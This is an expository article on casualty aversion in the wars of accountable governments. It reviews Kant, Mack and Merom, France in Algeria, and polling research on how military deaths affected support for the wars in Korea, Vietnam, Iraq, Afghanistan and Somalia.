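# Casualty aversion and domestic limits on the use of superior military power

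## The argument that accountable governments lose wars they could win

Casualty aversion is an unwillingness among the public, politicians or officers to accept losses in war. Political scientists and soldiers use it to explain why, since 1945, states with far more troops, money and weapons than their opponents have given up wars without their armies being beaten in the field. France left Algeria in 1962 although its army dominated the battlefield. The United States left Vietnam, and Israel left most of Lebanon, while each was still much stronger than its opponent. On the usual account, citizens tired of losing soldiers in a war their country had no need to fight, and leaders who depended on those citizens ended it.

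The argument concerns accountable governments, meaning those in which voters, a legislature or a party can remove or punish leaders for how a war goes. Democracies are the obvious examples, but a one-party state also qualifies if the party can dismiss its leader. The argument applies above all to wars of choice, which a government enters even though its country's survival is not at stake. The American diplomat Richard Haass popularized the phrase by contrasting wars of choice with wars of necessity. In *When Democracies Choose War*, Katz (2017) found this division too clean because nearly every war involves some choice, and placed wars on a continuum instead. In 1898, for example, Spain did not threaten American survival, but President William McKinley arguably faced so much pressure at home that refusing to fight would have put his political future at risk. Leaders who want a war try to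 present it as close to a war of necessity.

Casualties include soldiers killed and wounded, while deaths include only those killed. Casualty aversion is an attitude, whereas casualty sensitivity measures how far support for a war falls as a country's own losses rise, so a public may hate every loss and still support a war after thousands of them. Most of the disputed cases are small wars, in which a strong state fights a much weaker opponent, often an insurgency. "Small" refers to the imbalance between the sides, so Vietnam counts as a small war.

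### Kant on who pays for a war

Immanuel Kant made a version of this argument long before these cases, in *On Perpetual Peace* (1795, translated by Ian Johnston in 2012), as part of a plan for ending war between states. Kant reasoned that if a government needs its citizens' consent to go to war, they will hesitate, because they would have to do the fighting, pay for the war out of their own goods, repair the damage, and carry a debt that new wars would keep them from ever paying off. A monarch who treats the state as his property faces none of this. His meals, hunting and court holidays go on as before, so he can start a war for petty reasons, "as if it were a sort of pleasant outing".

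Kant called the safer kind of state "republican" and warned against confusing it with a "democratic" one. He wanted representative government, with the executive separate from the legislature, and he thought direct democracy was a form of despotism. According to Classics of Strategy's *Kant and the Birth of Modern Idealism*, he also held that citizens must consent, through their representatives, to each declaration of war and not only to war in general.

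This explains why such states would start fewer wars, but Kant did not claim that they would lose the ones they started. His reasoning also depends on who bears the burdens of war rather than on who can vote. For Kant's purposes, a voter whose relatives stay at home and whose taxes do not rise is much like a monarch who can go to war without personal sacrifice.

### Mack on unequal stakes

In *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, the political scientist Andrew Mack (1975) pointed out that France had held Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of about 15,000 men. By 1954 it had nearly 200,000 there, and it lost. The United States later sent 500,000 and withdrew as well. A shortage of force could hardly explain these defeats, since the losers had deployed many times more troops than the earlier conquerors needed.

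Mack's explanation starts from the fact that the insurgents cannot invade the stronger country. The war is therefore total for the insurgents, who face occupation, but limited for the stronger country, which at worst loses a war abroad. A government puts a total war ahead of everything else it does, but a limited war has to compete with welfare spending, low taxes and the other plans of people in power. At the peak in 1968, American troops in Vietnam amounted to about a quarter of one per cent of the US population. The United States had many more men, but politics kept the government from sending them. As the war drags on, the groups that bear its burdens ask why they should, politicians take sides, and the dispute itself adds to the damage the war does at home.

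The insurgents can therefore succeed without winning battles, as long as they survive and keep inflicting losses. Robert Cassidy, a US Army officer quoted in the journal Azure in 2006, argued that "big powers do not necessarily lose small wars; they simply fail to win them". He also argued that big powers tolerate fewer casualties in small wars than their opponents do.

The stronger army faces a dilemma that Mack took from the guerrilla strategists Mao Tse-tung and Vo Nguyen Giap. Spreading out to hold territory leaves its units vulnerable to attack, while concentrating them leaves areas unguarded. More troops would solve both problems but increase the burden at home, and withdrawing troops to calm the public makes the military problem worse. The Tet offensive of 1968 shows that military and political results can differ sharply. By the American military's body count, the communist attackers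 suffered a dramatic defeat. Yet the US government then refused, for the first time, a request for more troops (another 200,000), and President Lyndon Johnson decided not to run again.

Mack's argument differs from the popular version in two ways. He thought dead soldiers and wrecked equipment mattered strategically only once they caused political and psychological damage, and he did not say how much damage a given loss would cause. He also thought the type of government was secondary. He granted that open societies are more exposed to protest, but argued that a long limited war will divide the rulers of a closed society too. Portugal, a dictatorship, was fighting three colonial wars in Africa as he wrote, and its elite was split over them. Shortly after Mack finished the main text, officers overthrew the regime, and the new government stopped insisting on keeping the colonies. This is good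 evidence for Mack's view and a reason not to assume that only voters can end a war. The Soviet interventions in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 fit his argument less well. Mack's explanation was that Soviet forces crushed resistance too quickly for attrition to begin, and that Moscow had a large security interest at stake.

### Merom on losses and brutality

If unequal stakes decided small wars, the weaker side should win nearly all of them, since it nearly always has more to lose. The political scientist Gil Merom raised this objection to theories based on motivation in *How Democracies Lose Small Wars* (2003). Rebels against ancient empires risked extinction and mostly lost. The Kurds and the Tibetans have had at least as much reason to fight as the Algerians had, but they failed. Theories based on motivation also risk being circular, because it is easy to infer the strength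 of a side's will from its victory. The objection is weaker against Mack, who took the insurgents' survival for granted and asked only what happened next. But it remains to be explained why only some weaker sides win, and Merom looked for the answer inside the stronger state.

His thesis is that democracies fail in small wars because they find it very hard to raise violence to the level that would win. That is a wider claim than one about casualties. As Arreguín-Toft (2005), reviewing *How Democracies Lose Small Wars*, summarized it, society keeps the state from making the necessary sacrifice in casualties "sustained and inflicted" alike. Merom built the thesis from three concepts:

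- *Instrumental dependence* is the degree to which the state relies on society for the means of war, mostly soldiers.
- *Normative difference* is the distance between the state and its liberal citizens over what losses, and what brutality, are acceptable.
- *Political relevance* is the influence those citizens have over policy or its results.

According to this theory, a democracy loses a long small war when it depends heavily on society for soldiers and its most influential citizens disagree too deeply with the government.

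Merom argued that to win a war, a state needs a public that will tolerate some mix of its own losses and violence against others. The less the public tolerates of one, the more it must tolerate of the other. A state whose public refused to accept either one at all could not win a ground war, however much it tolerated of the other. Democracies fall somewhat short on both, and their attempts to close the gap widen it. The process runs roughly as follows, though Merom allowed that the steps can overlap.

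1. The insurgency grows, and the government sends more soldiers, many of them conscripts or reservists.
2. Losses mount, and citizens start to ask whether the war is worth them.
3. To hold its losses down, the army turns to heavier firepower and harsher methods.
4. News of those methods reaches home and creates moral opposition. Deaths in a war that looks immoral seem more pointless still.
5. If the government fights on, it deceives the public, censors the press and prosecutes critics. People with no strong view of the war now see a threat to their own democracy.
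6. The government loses legitimacy and cannot sustain the war.

A government can stop earlier by going on the defensive in the field, but then the insurgents take the initiative and the government eventually has to retreat.

This sequence does not require a majority. Merom had in mind an articulate minority, often from the educated middle class, with access to newspapers and Parliament. The economist John Quiggin (2004) made the same point about the draft in *Merom review*, observing that a democracy has trouble conscripting people for a war that even a fairly small minority strongly opposes. The theory stops applying to very small wars, because the state hardly depends on society to fight them. Quiggin (2004), in another piece on the book titled *How Democracies Lose Small Wars*, noted that a government can fight a war like the American invasion of Grenada in 1983 with spare professional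 forces and no special authorization, and can usually finish before opposition forms.

Merom studied two cases in depth, France in Algeria and Israel in Lebanon, and chose them because the democracy failed. The choice was reasonable because he wanted to trace how failure happens, but these cases cannot show how often democracies fail or whether other states fail less often. Answering those questions requires statistical tests across many wars.

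### France in Algeria, 1954–1962

France had ruled Algeria for some 130 years and treated it in law as French territory. About a million settlers lived there. When the National Liberation Front (FLN) began its uprising in late 1954, nearly the whole French political class, left and right, wanted to keep Algeria. François Mitterrand, then interior minister, said the only negotiation was war.

For about a year the government tried to fight without involving French society. It used units it already had and described the fighting as police operations against outlaws, but the FLN still grew. In 1956 the Socialist prime minister Guy Mollet, whose electoral alliance had campaigned for peace in Algeria, recalled reservists in large numbers and lengthened conscripts' service from 18 to 27 months. French forces in Algeria rose from about 57,000 in November 1954 to about 400,000 in 1956.

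The call-up put Algeria at the top of French politics. In December 1955, 25 per cent of people in a national poll had named North Africa as the country's most important problem; by April 1956 the figure was 63 per cent. Some reservists resisted. About 400 of them refused to board a train at the Gare de Lyon in Paris in September 1955, and between April and June 1956 there were 77 street demonstrations across 36 of France's departments. But the protests were short-lived, and most of those who marched had a direct connection to the war or belonged to the Communist Party. When pollsters asked people about their own families' problems, the war almost vanished, as Merom's figures show:

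| Poll | Algeria is France's main problem | Algeria is a main problem for my family | Money is a main problem for my family |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1956 | 63% | 12% | 46% |
| July 1956 | 60% | 7% | 40% |
| September 1957 | 51% | 6% | 55% |
| January 1958 | 37% | 3% | 58% |

The French army was winning on the ground. In January 1957 General Jacques Massu's paratroopers took over policing in Algiers, and in nine months they destroyed the FLN's network there. By 1958 electric fences and minefields along the Tunisian and Moroccan borders had cut off most of the rebels' supplies. The FLN then had some 20,000 regular fighters inside Algeria, while about 88,000 Algerian Muslims were serving on the French side, rising to some 200,000 in 1961. In 1960 Ferhat Abbas, the head of the FLN's government in exile, warned his colleagues that the underground forces could not survive long without fresh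 troops, weapons and money.

Between 25,000 and 30,000 French soldiers died in eight years of war in Algeria, about a third of them in accidents. Low estimates put the FLN's dead at 140,000. If the French army had shared the danger evenly, its death toll would have been higher, or at least the deaths would have fallen on different families. Around 90 per cent of its soldiers manned fixed posts, while 30,000 to 40,000 mobile troops, many from the Foreign Legion, did the most dangerous work. Students could put off their service for years.

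Soldiers who had seen torture during the Battle of Algiers described it in letters and books, and the news reached France. General Jacques de Bollardière gave up his command in March 1957 rather than use Massu's methods, and said so publicly. The army sentenced him to two months in a fortress, compared with thirty days for another general who had plotted a coup the year before. The police commissioner of Algiers, Paul Teitgen, whom the Gestapo had once tortured, resigned that September and later estimated that more than 3,000 people had "disappeared" during the battle. The government responded by opening official inquiries with little power and by pressuring its critics, detaining journalists, searching their homes and seizing books. Henri Alleg's account of his own torture had sold some 65,000 copies before the authorities seized it.

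In 1958 a revolt by settlers and officers who feared that Paris would abandon Algeria brought down the Fourth Republic, and Charles de Gaulle took power. He repaired the state's finances. Spending on Algeria peaked at 2.8 per cent of national income in 1959 and then declined, so France could have afforded to continue the war. Instead, de Gaulle put self-determination to a referendum in January 1961, survived a generals' putsch in Algiers that many conscripts refused to follow, and conceded independence in 1962. The FLN achieved all its aims, including recognition as the Algerians' sole representative and a country with its territory intact.

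It is hard to describe this as a military defeat, and casualties explain it less well than they first seem to. Mack thought the French opposed the war mainly because of the lives and money they were losing and the political strife it caused among them, and only in small part because of the suffering of the Algerians. Merom disagreed, writing that French debate never really centred on battle deaths and that the most divisive issue was how the army behaved. His account is far more detailed, and the polls on family worries support it.

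French deaths may still have mattered. Merom suspected, though he called it speculation, that people said little about deaths because most draftees ran no great risk. The government had kept that risk low, partly by letting the army use whatever methods it liked. If so, casualty aversion shaped how officials planned the war, and the public reacted to the brutality that followed. De Gaulle's motives are also uncertain. In April 1961 he said that decolonization was in France's interest, but Merom could not tell whether he believed the economic case or merely found it a good way to win support for withdrawal.

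### The chain from deaths to defeat

The popular argument is a causal chain with four links. Deaths among a country's own soldiers lower public support for the war. Lower support puts pressure on leaders through elections, legislatures or their own parties. Leaders under pressure cap troop numbers, restrict operations or withdraw, and that change of policy decides the outcome. Each link can fail on its own. A public can accept heavy losses, a leader can ignore a hostile public, and a state can cut back its effort and still get most of what it wanted. Even if each link held 70 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold in only about one war in four. Algeria clearly supports the last link but gives much weaker support to the first.

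Whatever the public thinks, governments cannot use an army without soldiers' consent, meaning their willingness to enlist, stay and carry out orders. Mack noted that in the last years of the Vietnam War, American troops mutinied, deserted and sometimes murdered officers who were too keen on dangerous patrols. Some senior officers wanted to leave Vietnam before morale collapsed completely. A dictator who censored every newspaper would still face this problem, as Portugal's rulers found in 1974.

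Both restraints depend on people doing the fighting. Kant complained that a state which pays men to kill uses them as "mere machines and tools". If a state could send actual machines, few of its soldiers would die, it would not have to call up reservists, and far fewer soldiers could hinder it by refusing to fight. More wars might then resemble Grenada, which the United States fought with forces it had to spare. But such wars would still cost money, and there would still be people on the other side. Merom's theory implies that a government which lowers the risk to its own soldiers by using more violence will meet more moral opposition, and in France that was the opposition that mattered. It is therefore unclear how much of the restraint on accountable governments would survive if their own soldiers stopped dying.

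## How military deaths change public support for a war

In most long wars, support falls as the death toll rises. We would expect this pattern if deaths reduce support, but it is weak evidence that they do, because a death toll can only rise over time. Support would also slope downward if plotted against the number of days since the war began. The length of the war, accumulating bad news and growing disagreement among politicians could each turn people against it.

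### What the polls record

The classic evidence comes from American polls on the Korean and Vietnam wars, which the political scientist John Mueller (1971) collected in *Trends in Popular Support for the Wars in Korea and Vietnam*. Different polling organizations often asked different questions, and the wording strongly affected the answers. In December 1950, after China had entered the Korean War, 39 per cent of Americans said that going into the war had not been a mistake, while 55 per cent said it had been right to send troops "to stop the Communist invasion of South Korea". A researcher who compared answers to the two questions without adjusting for the wording could find a 16-point change in opinion where there was none.

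Answers to the "mistake" question also don't show whether people who call a war a mistake want to leave it or fight it harder. Sidman and Norpoth (2012), in *Fighting to win*, pointed out that in poll after poll during the Korean War, more Americans favoured a stronger stand than favoured pulling out. The record is also incomplete, because pollsters asked the question in barely half the months of the Korean War and about a third of the months of the Vietnam War.

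### Mueller's logarithm

Mueller matched each poll to the number of American casualties up to that date, counting the killed, wounded and missing. In both wars, support fell by about 15 percentage points each time casualties grew tenfold. For the "mistake" question, Mueller's equations were:

- Korea: support = 114.5 − 14.9 × log₁₀(casualties)
- Vietnam: support = 121.7 − 15.8 × log₁₀(casualties)

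A base-10 logarithm counts factors of ten, so it is 3 for 1,000 casualties, 4 for 10,000 and 5 for 100,000. Putting numbers into the equations gives these levels of support:

| Casualties so far | Korea | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 74% |
| 10,000 | 55% | 59% |
| 20,000 | 50% | 54% |
| 100,000 | 40% | 43% |

An increase from 1,000 casualties to 10,000 lowers support by about 15 points. An increase from 10,000 to 20,000 adds slightly more casualties but lowers support by only about 4.5 points, because the base-10 logarithm of 2 is about 0.3, and 0.3 × 15 is 4.5. The 900 casualties between 100 and 1,000 reduce support as much as the 90,000 between 10,000 and 100,000.

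Mueller's explanation was that supporters differ in how committed they are. People who had misgivings from the start stop supporting the war after fairly small losses. Those who remain are harder to dissuade, so support falls by the same amount again only after far larger losses. The public as a whole therefore seems to become less sensitive to losses, even if no individual does.

If Mueller was right, a government gains little public support by reducing the rate of casualties partway through a war. If it has already suffered 10,000 casualties and then takes 5,000 more instead of 10,000 more, support falls by a further 2.6 points instead of 4.5. To keep support 15 points higher, it would have to hold total casualties since the first day of the war to a tenth of what they would otherwise have been.

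The equations fit the polls closely, accounting for 83 per cent of the variation in support for the Korean War and 90 per cent for the Vietnam War. They cannot be right at the start of a war, since the Vietnam equation gives support above 100 per cent until there have been about 24 casualties. This matters little for wars of this size, but more when applying the curve to an intervention with a few dozen deaths.

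In *Casualties, Public Opinion, and Presidential Policy During the Vietnam War*, a study for the US Air Force, Lorell and Kelley (1985) judged that casualties were probably the single most important cause of the fall in public support for the Korean and Vietnam wars. They recommended that the United States design its strategies and weapons for limited wars to keep American casualties low. Their study grew out of a project on unmanned systems for such wars.

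### Deaths or turning points?

Mueller conceded that any quantity that rose steadily during the wars would have fitted the polls reasonably well, but he had good reason to prefer casualties. American losses mounted within months in Korea but over years in Vietnam. If the passage of time wore down support, support should have fallen at a similar rate in both wars. It did not, but the two declines look very similar when plotted against the logarithm of casualties.

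But two wars give only one comparison, and each had a major turning point. Sidman and Norpoth repeated the test with more polls and a statistical method that can handle missing months. They counted only deaths. In a simple regression, support still fell by 20.5 points for each tenfold rise in deaths in Korea and by 9.6 points in Vietnam. When they controlled for China's entry into the Korean War, the Tet offensive in Vietnam, and the change of president in each war, the effect disappeared in Korea and shrank to 3.6 points in Vietnam.

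Sidman and Norpoth concluded that deaths had little or no effect of their own on public support, and that support collapsed because people stopped expecting to win. The timing of the falls supports this conclusion. In Korea, support dropped from 63 per cent in September 1950 to 39 per cent in December, and China entered the war between those dates. A simple regression on deaths would have predicted a fall from only 52 to 47 per cent. In Vietnam, support was the same in November 1967 as in November 1964, despite nearly three years of heavy fighting. Most Americans turned against the war only after Tet.

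The evidence for Korea doesn't support a claim this strong. The margin of error there is about 28 points either way, so the data are compatible with no effect, with Mueller's 15 points, or with something larger. Treating China's entry as a rival explanation is also a problem, because Chinese troops killed a great many Americans, and a method that attributes the whole drop in support to their arrival leaves little for those deaths to explain. The Vietnam estimate is more precise, between roughly zero and 7 points. So Mueller's 15 points is probably too high for Vietnam, and part of what he attributed to casualties was due to the shock of the Tet Offensive.

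### Recent losses, local losses and trends

Another way to separate the effect of deaths from the effect of time is to use monthly losses instead of the running total, since monthly losses can fall as well as rise. In *War, casualties, and public opinion* (1998), Gartner and Segura used Mueller's own polls and found that recent losses helped to explain opinion while the rate of loss was accelerating. They objected to using the logarithm of the national total because it is bound to be correlated with time, makes very different wars look alike, and gives too little weight to decisive events.

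They classed losses as rising or falling by comparing casualties over the previous 120 days with casualties over the 120 days before that. Recent losses predicted opinion better when losses were rising, and total losses predicted it better when losses were falling. This is because a month of heavy losses can turn people against a war, and those who already think too many soldiers have died do not change their minds when losses fall.

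Losses also differ from place to place, so researchers can compare people at the same stage of the same war. Gartner, Segura and Michael Wilkening matched nine Vietnam-era polls of about 6,500 Californians to deaths in their home counties. According to UC Davis' *Local casualties key to opinion of war, study finds*, people were less likely to support the war if their county had recently suffered a high death rate. The effect held in the early years and through Tet. Soon afterwards, losses began to slow and local deaths stopped predicting opinion.

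The comparison between counties is better evidence than a national trend, because national news reaches every county and so cannot easily explain the differences between them. But counties that sent more young men to war may also have differed in some other way that affected their politics, and the comparison covers only one state.

Gartner later turned to experiments, in which the researcher controls what losses people read about. Gartner (2008), in *The Multiple Effects of Casualties on Public Support for War*, argued that people use losses to predict a war's eventual toll and outcome, and that they judge recent losses against earlier ones. A hundred deaths this month look like progress if there were 200 last month, but like the start of something worse if there were 50. In six experiments with almost 3,000 people, three of them about the Iraq War, recent losses, their trend, and the combination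 of the two all affected support. Random assignment makes it possible to establish these effects as causal within the experiments, but not to determine how much attention people pay to the trend outside them.

### Iraq as a test

Researchers could test these ideas on the Iraq War, which none of the ideas had been developed to explain. In *Did the Iraq War Have a Body Bag Effect?*, Bahador and Walker averaged 439 polls into monthly figures from March 2003 to December 2008. Support for the war fell from 72 to 35 per cent as total American deaths rose from 65 to 4,221.

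Mueller's curve fit the data surprisingly well. By May 2004 there had been 820 deaths and support had fallen by 23 points. Over the rest of the period, there were about 3,400 more deaths and support fell by another 14 points. Both falls work out at about 20 points for a tenfold rise in deaths. Bahador and Walker's own estimate, which corrects for the tendency of each month to resemble the last, was about 17 points. Once they included total deaths, monthly deaths explained almost nothing more about the change in support.

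Bahador and Walker also looked for sudden changes in support. There were 18 months in which deaths rose or fell by more than half from the month before, and support then moved in the expected direction in only half of those cases. Support also did not reliably fall after the toll passed a round number, though the thousandth death may have been an exception. The largest monthly fall in support in their data came in March 2004, just after one of the least deadly months of the war up to then. They attribute that fall to the growing insurgency.

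The result is weaker evidence against Gartner and Segura's theory than it looks. When Bahador and Walker repeated the 120-day test, recent losses mattered when losses were rising and total losses mattered when they were falling, as the theory predicts. Recent losses did not matter when losses were falling, nor did total losses when they were rising. Bahador and Walker still judged that total losses explained opinion better overall.

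A fading pre-war rally, rather than casualties, could explain the steep early fall in support for the Iraq war. Support had risen by up to 20 points in the last months before the invasion, as people rallied behind a war that had come to look inevitable. It then fell by about the same amount in the first year or so. Some of those people might have stopped supporting the war even if very few soldiers had died. As a rally fades, support falls steeply at first and then more slowly, much like Mueller's curve, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart using one country's monthly averages.

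All sides agree that losses matter more early in a war. Gartner and Segura (2021), in *Conflict Dynamics across Space and Time*, found that losses broken down by hometown and date explained opinion on the Korean and Vietnam wars better than Mueller's measure, the logarithm of total losses. They also found that the effect weakened later in the wars, as people's expectations became more fixed. Mueller's explanation is that the people whose support was weakest had already turned against the war. Either way, a government cannot count on the public being as patient at the start of a war as it seems to be in the later years.

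### Afghanistan, day by day

The strongest evidence that deaths themselves move opinion comes from the war in Afghanistan. Fetzer, Souza and colleagues (2023), in *Losing on the Home Front?*, used surveys of 26,776 people in nine countries that had sent troops: the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Australia. Between 2007 and 2011, Pew asked people there, in its Global Attitudes survey, whether American and NATO troops should stay until the situation was stable or leave as soon as possible, and about 54 per cent wanted them to leave.

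Each round of interviews took days or weeks, so some people answered just before soldiers from their country died and others just after. The method compares these two groups within the same country and year. The insurgents did not time their attacks around the interviews, and anything that changes slowly, such as weariness with the war or the state of party politics, should be nearly the same for both groups. Fetzer and colleagues also adjusted for age, sex, income and education.

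They counted deaths in the seven days before each interview and estimated how much one more death changed the answers. They did the same for newspaper articles that mentioned Afghanistan or Kabul, measuring the number of articles in standard deviations (one is a typical swing in coverage).

| One more death | Support for withdrawal | Newspaper articles |
|---|---|---|
| Own soldier, killed by the enemy | +0.8 points | +0.11 |
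| Own soldier, accident or natural causes | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Allied soldier, killed by the enemy | +0.2 points | +0.03 |
| Own soldier, killed in the week *after* the interview | none | none |

The last row checks whether some hidden trend was driving both deaths and opinion. If so, deaths that had not happened yet would also seem to affect the answers, and they do not. The main result also held when the researchers left out each country in turn.

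One death raised support for withdrawal by 0.8 points, a large effect that faded quickly. A death on the most recent day raised it by 1.6 points, while a death two to seven days earlier raised it by 0.6. In a week when a country lost more soldiers than it usually did, support for withdrawal was about 4.5 points higher, though that estimate is less certain.

These effects should not be added up over a whole war. At 0.8 points each, the more than 2,000 American military deaths in Afghanistan would have raised support for withdrawal by more than 1,600 points, which is impossible. Most of the effect must therefore wear off, or shrink as deaths become familiar. There are signs that it shrinks, because people responded less to deaths after December 2009, when the United States announced that it was sending many more troops. Fetzer and colleagues warned that their method cannot measure the long-term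 effect of accumulated losses.

This helps reconcile their result with Mueller's. On Mueller's curve, each additional casualty after the first thousand lowers support by less than a hundredth of a point, over a hundred times less than the effect in Afghanistan. But Fetzer and colleagues measured how people react in the week after a death, while Mueller tried to measure what remains after months or years. The Afghan study shows that deaths can move opinion, which Mueller's method could not establish, but it is little help in estimating how far support will have fallen by the fifth year of a war.

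Unlike combat deaths, deaths in accidents, such as vehicle crashes, produced no clear change in opinion in the study by Fetzer and colleagues, even though the family's loss is the same. Their explanation is that a combat death also gives people information about how the war is going. But accidents also attracted no extra news coverage, so people may not have heard about them.

To check the result, the same researchers ran an experiment on 1,029 Americans in 2020. Everyone read that the war in Afghanistan was the longest in modern American history. One group also read how many American troops had died in action, and another read the figure for NATO allies. Everyone then chose whether to send more troops, keep the same number, reduce the number or withdraw completely.

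Reading about American deaths moved the average answer towards withdrawal by between 0.13 and 0.20 of a step on this four-step scale. The paper describes the larger figure as making people up to 20 per cent more likely to support withdrawal, but moving the average answer by a fifth of a step is not the same as a 20 per cent increase in likelihood. Reading about allied deaths had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance, as could the difference between the two groups. The result is therefore consistent with the survey evidence but adds little support to it. Fetzer and colleagues cite a similar experiment, published by Tanisha Fazal in 2021, in which the number of casualties made no difference to Americans' views of a hypothetical deployment to Syria.

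### How the news carries deaths to the public

Few citizens see a soldier die or know the family, so most learn about deaths from the news. To find times when unrelated events reduced newspaper coverage of the war, Fetzer and colleagues used major sports matches. They chose basketball in the United States, hockey in Canada and football in Europe. The dates of these matches were unrelated to events in Afghanistan. The teams were clubs rather than national sides, so the matches were unlikely to stir up patriotism.

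On ordinary days, each combat death in the past week raised support for withdrawal by 0.7 points. Among people who answered on the day of a big match or the day after, deaths had no detectable effect. Newspaper coverage still rose after a death, but by about 40 per cent less than usual.

The test is clever but fragile. Only about 3 per cent of respondents, some 860 people, were interviewed around a big match, and the matches coincided with both interviews and combat deaths only in the United States and Britain. The difference in opinion is statistically significant only by the loosest of the usual standards. Oddly, the effect on opinion disappeared completely when the extra coverage fell by less than half. Television may have cut the story more than newspapers did, or people thinking about a final may notice less of everything else. Some of it may be luck. The result makes it likely that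 news coverage matters, but it is poor evidence of how much.

After a death, the amount of coverage changed more than its tone. The papers printed more articles about Afghanistan, and so more negative words in total, but the average article was no more negative than before. News organizations may also play down casualties in general. Althaus (2014) found this tendency in coverage of five wars over about a century, and it changed little even though the wars differed greatly in censorship and in the scale of losses.

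Mueller gives the media a much smaller role. In an article for the Cato Institute about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, he argued that no amount of censorship can hide the two facts that matter most, that the war is still going on and that "our people are dying in it". Support for the Korean War eroded much as it later did for Vietnam, although the Korean War drew few protests. In Iraq, news of the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib lowered support and the capture of Saddam Hussein raised it, but both effects mostly faded within months.

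Mueller also noted that people have a poor idea of how many soldiers have died, and that their guesses do not correlate well with their views of the war. This is a problem for his own theory, because people can hardly respond to the logarithm of a number they do not know. He answered that they judge roughly whether the war is worth the losses so far. Frequent reports of deaths could influence that judgment even if nobody knows the total. The two views are therefore compatible over different periods, since a cup final might distract people from a death for two days but probably not for five years.

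### What a fall in support leaves open

The curve describes how fast support falls, but not how many deaths a public will tolerate. In a count for the Cato Institute, Mueller found that support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam dropped below half after about 19,000 American battle deaths, while support for the war in Iraq dropped below half after only about 1,500. He attributed the difference to how much Americans thought was at stake.

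Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States or from countries that fought beside it in Afghanistan. These countries have a fairly free press and regular polls, and the Americans who died in Iraq and Afghanistan were volunteers. Israel, India and Turkey also hold elections and lose soldiers, but the estimate that support falls 15 points with each tenfold rise in casualties may not apply to them. The results are even less likely to apply in a one-party state, where newspapers may not report the deaths and people may not tell a stranger what they think. Fetzer and colleagues state that they assume a free press.

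Deaths can also make people want to escalate a war, at least for a while. After a bomb killed 241 American servicemen in Lebanon in 1983, the share of Americans who wanted to send more troops rose sharply. Mueller (2000) reports in *Public Opinion as a Constraint on U.S. Foreign Policy* that this reaction faded within days, while the share who wanted the troops out stayed high and then grew. A poll taken that first week would have misled a government about where opinion was going.

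Even a lasting fall in public support does not always change a government's policy. Support for the Iraq War dropped below 50 per cent in the spring of 2004. It was 38 per cent at the start of 2007, and the American government responded to its troubles in Iraq that year by sending more troops.

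## Why the same losses are accepted in some wars and not in others

In October 1993, 18 American servicemen died in a firefight in Mogadishu, Somalia. Within days President Bill Clinton agreed with leaders in Congress to bring the troops home by the end of March 1994. In November 2003, 16 Americans died when insurgents shot down a helicopter in Iraq, and most of the public still supported the war. Mueller's logarithm explains some of the difference, because 16 or 18 deaths reduce support more when few soldiers have already died, as in Somalia, than when several hundred have, as in Iraq. But it cannot explain why most Americans already wanted to leave Somalia before the firefight.

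Most explanations are based on whether people expect to win, what they think the war is for, or what politicians tell them about it. Some researchers also look at whose families suffer the losses.

### Somalia before the firefight

Deaths on peacekeeping missions led many American leaders to believe that the public will not support such a mission once Americans die on it. Burk (1999) tested this belief in *Public Support for Peacekeeping in Lebanon and Somalia*. Eric Larson and Bogdan Savych assembled the polls on Somalia in a 2005 RAND study, *American Public Support for U.S. Military Operations from Mogadishu to Baghdad*, and those polls fit this belief poorly.

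| Date | Support | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| December 1992 | about 75% | Troops go in to protect famine relief |
| June 1993 | 50–60% | The mission has widened to rebuilding the Somali state |
| September 1993 | about 40% | Security has worsened and Congress is turning against the mission |
| After 3–4 October 1993 | below 40% | 18 Americans have died in Mogadishu |

Support fell by about 35 points before the firefight and by perhaps another 5 to 10 after it. These figures are rough because some polls asked about the troops and others about Clinton's handling of the mission. But ABC News asked the same question before and after. In the week leading up to the fighting, 58 per cent wanted to pull out very soon, while 31 per cent wanted to stay until Somalia had a working government. On 5 October the figures were 64 and 28 per cent. The deaths mostly made people more impatient, as the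 share who wanted to leave immediately rose from 28 to 37 per cent.

This doesn't make casualties irrelevant. When the troops went in, 64 per cent of Americans told Gallup they were confident the mission would succeed with very few or no casualties. Worsening violence over the summer may have changed that expectation before many Americans had died.

The mission's purpose, its prospects and the mood in Congress all changed within a few months, and Larson and Savych admitted that it is very hard to say how much each contributed. Somalia is therefore good evidence against the claim that 18 deaths reversed public opinion, but it cannot show which rival explanation is right.

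### Expected success

In *Success Matters* (2006), Reifler, Gelpi and Feaver argued that people's tolerance for deaths depends on whether they think the war is right and whether they think it will succeed. The effect of each belief depends on the other, but expected success matters most. Deaths that can seem justified in a war that is being won seem wasted in a hopeless one. Feaver and Gelpi had earlier written that the public is "defeat phobic, not casualty phobic".

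*Casualties, Polls, and the Iraq War* (2006) is an exchange of letters in which Louis Klarevas challenged Gelpi and Reifler over evidence from the Iraq War. Part of that evidence was President George W. Bush's approval rating between March 2003 and October 2004. During the invasion, his approval rose even as soldiers died. Once the insurgency began, it fell steadily as the death toll grew. After the United States handed sovereignty back to an Iraqi government in mid-2004, soldiers kept dying at the same rate, but approval hovered around 50 per cent.

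Klarevas objected that many things besides the war affect a president's approval. Gelpi and Reifler replied that Bush's overall approval moved almost in step with approval of his handling of Iraq (a correlation of 0.95), and that they had controlled for the economy. A harder problem is that the last period overlapped with an election campaign, which could have steadied Bush's support among Republicans whatever was happening in Iraq.

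The researchers also asked people directly how many American deaths they would tolerate. In October 2003, when about 300 had died, 15 per cent would accept no more. By February 2004 the toll had passed 500 and that share had risen to 23 per cent. Klarevas took such shifts as proof that mounting deaths change minds. Gelpi and Reifler answered that the options had changed, since the survey now asked about 1,000 deaths instead of 500, and that the share willing to accept at least 5,000 had stayed between 25 and 30 per cent. Their reply is fair for the middle categories, but it doesn't explain why more people wanted no further deaths, because "no more" means the same whatever the other options are.

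Evidence from the autumn of 2004 supports their case better. The death toll passed 1,000 amid heavy news coverage, yet the share willing to accept 1,500 deaths rose from 44 per cent in June to at least 50 per cent in October. Klarevas noted that the October percentages added up to 104, so the size of the rise is uncertain.

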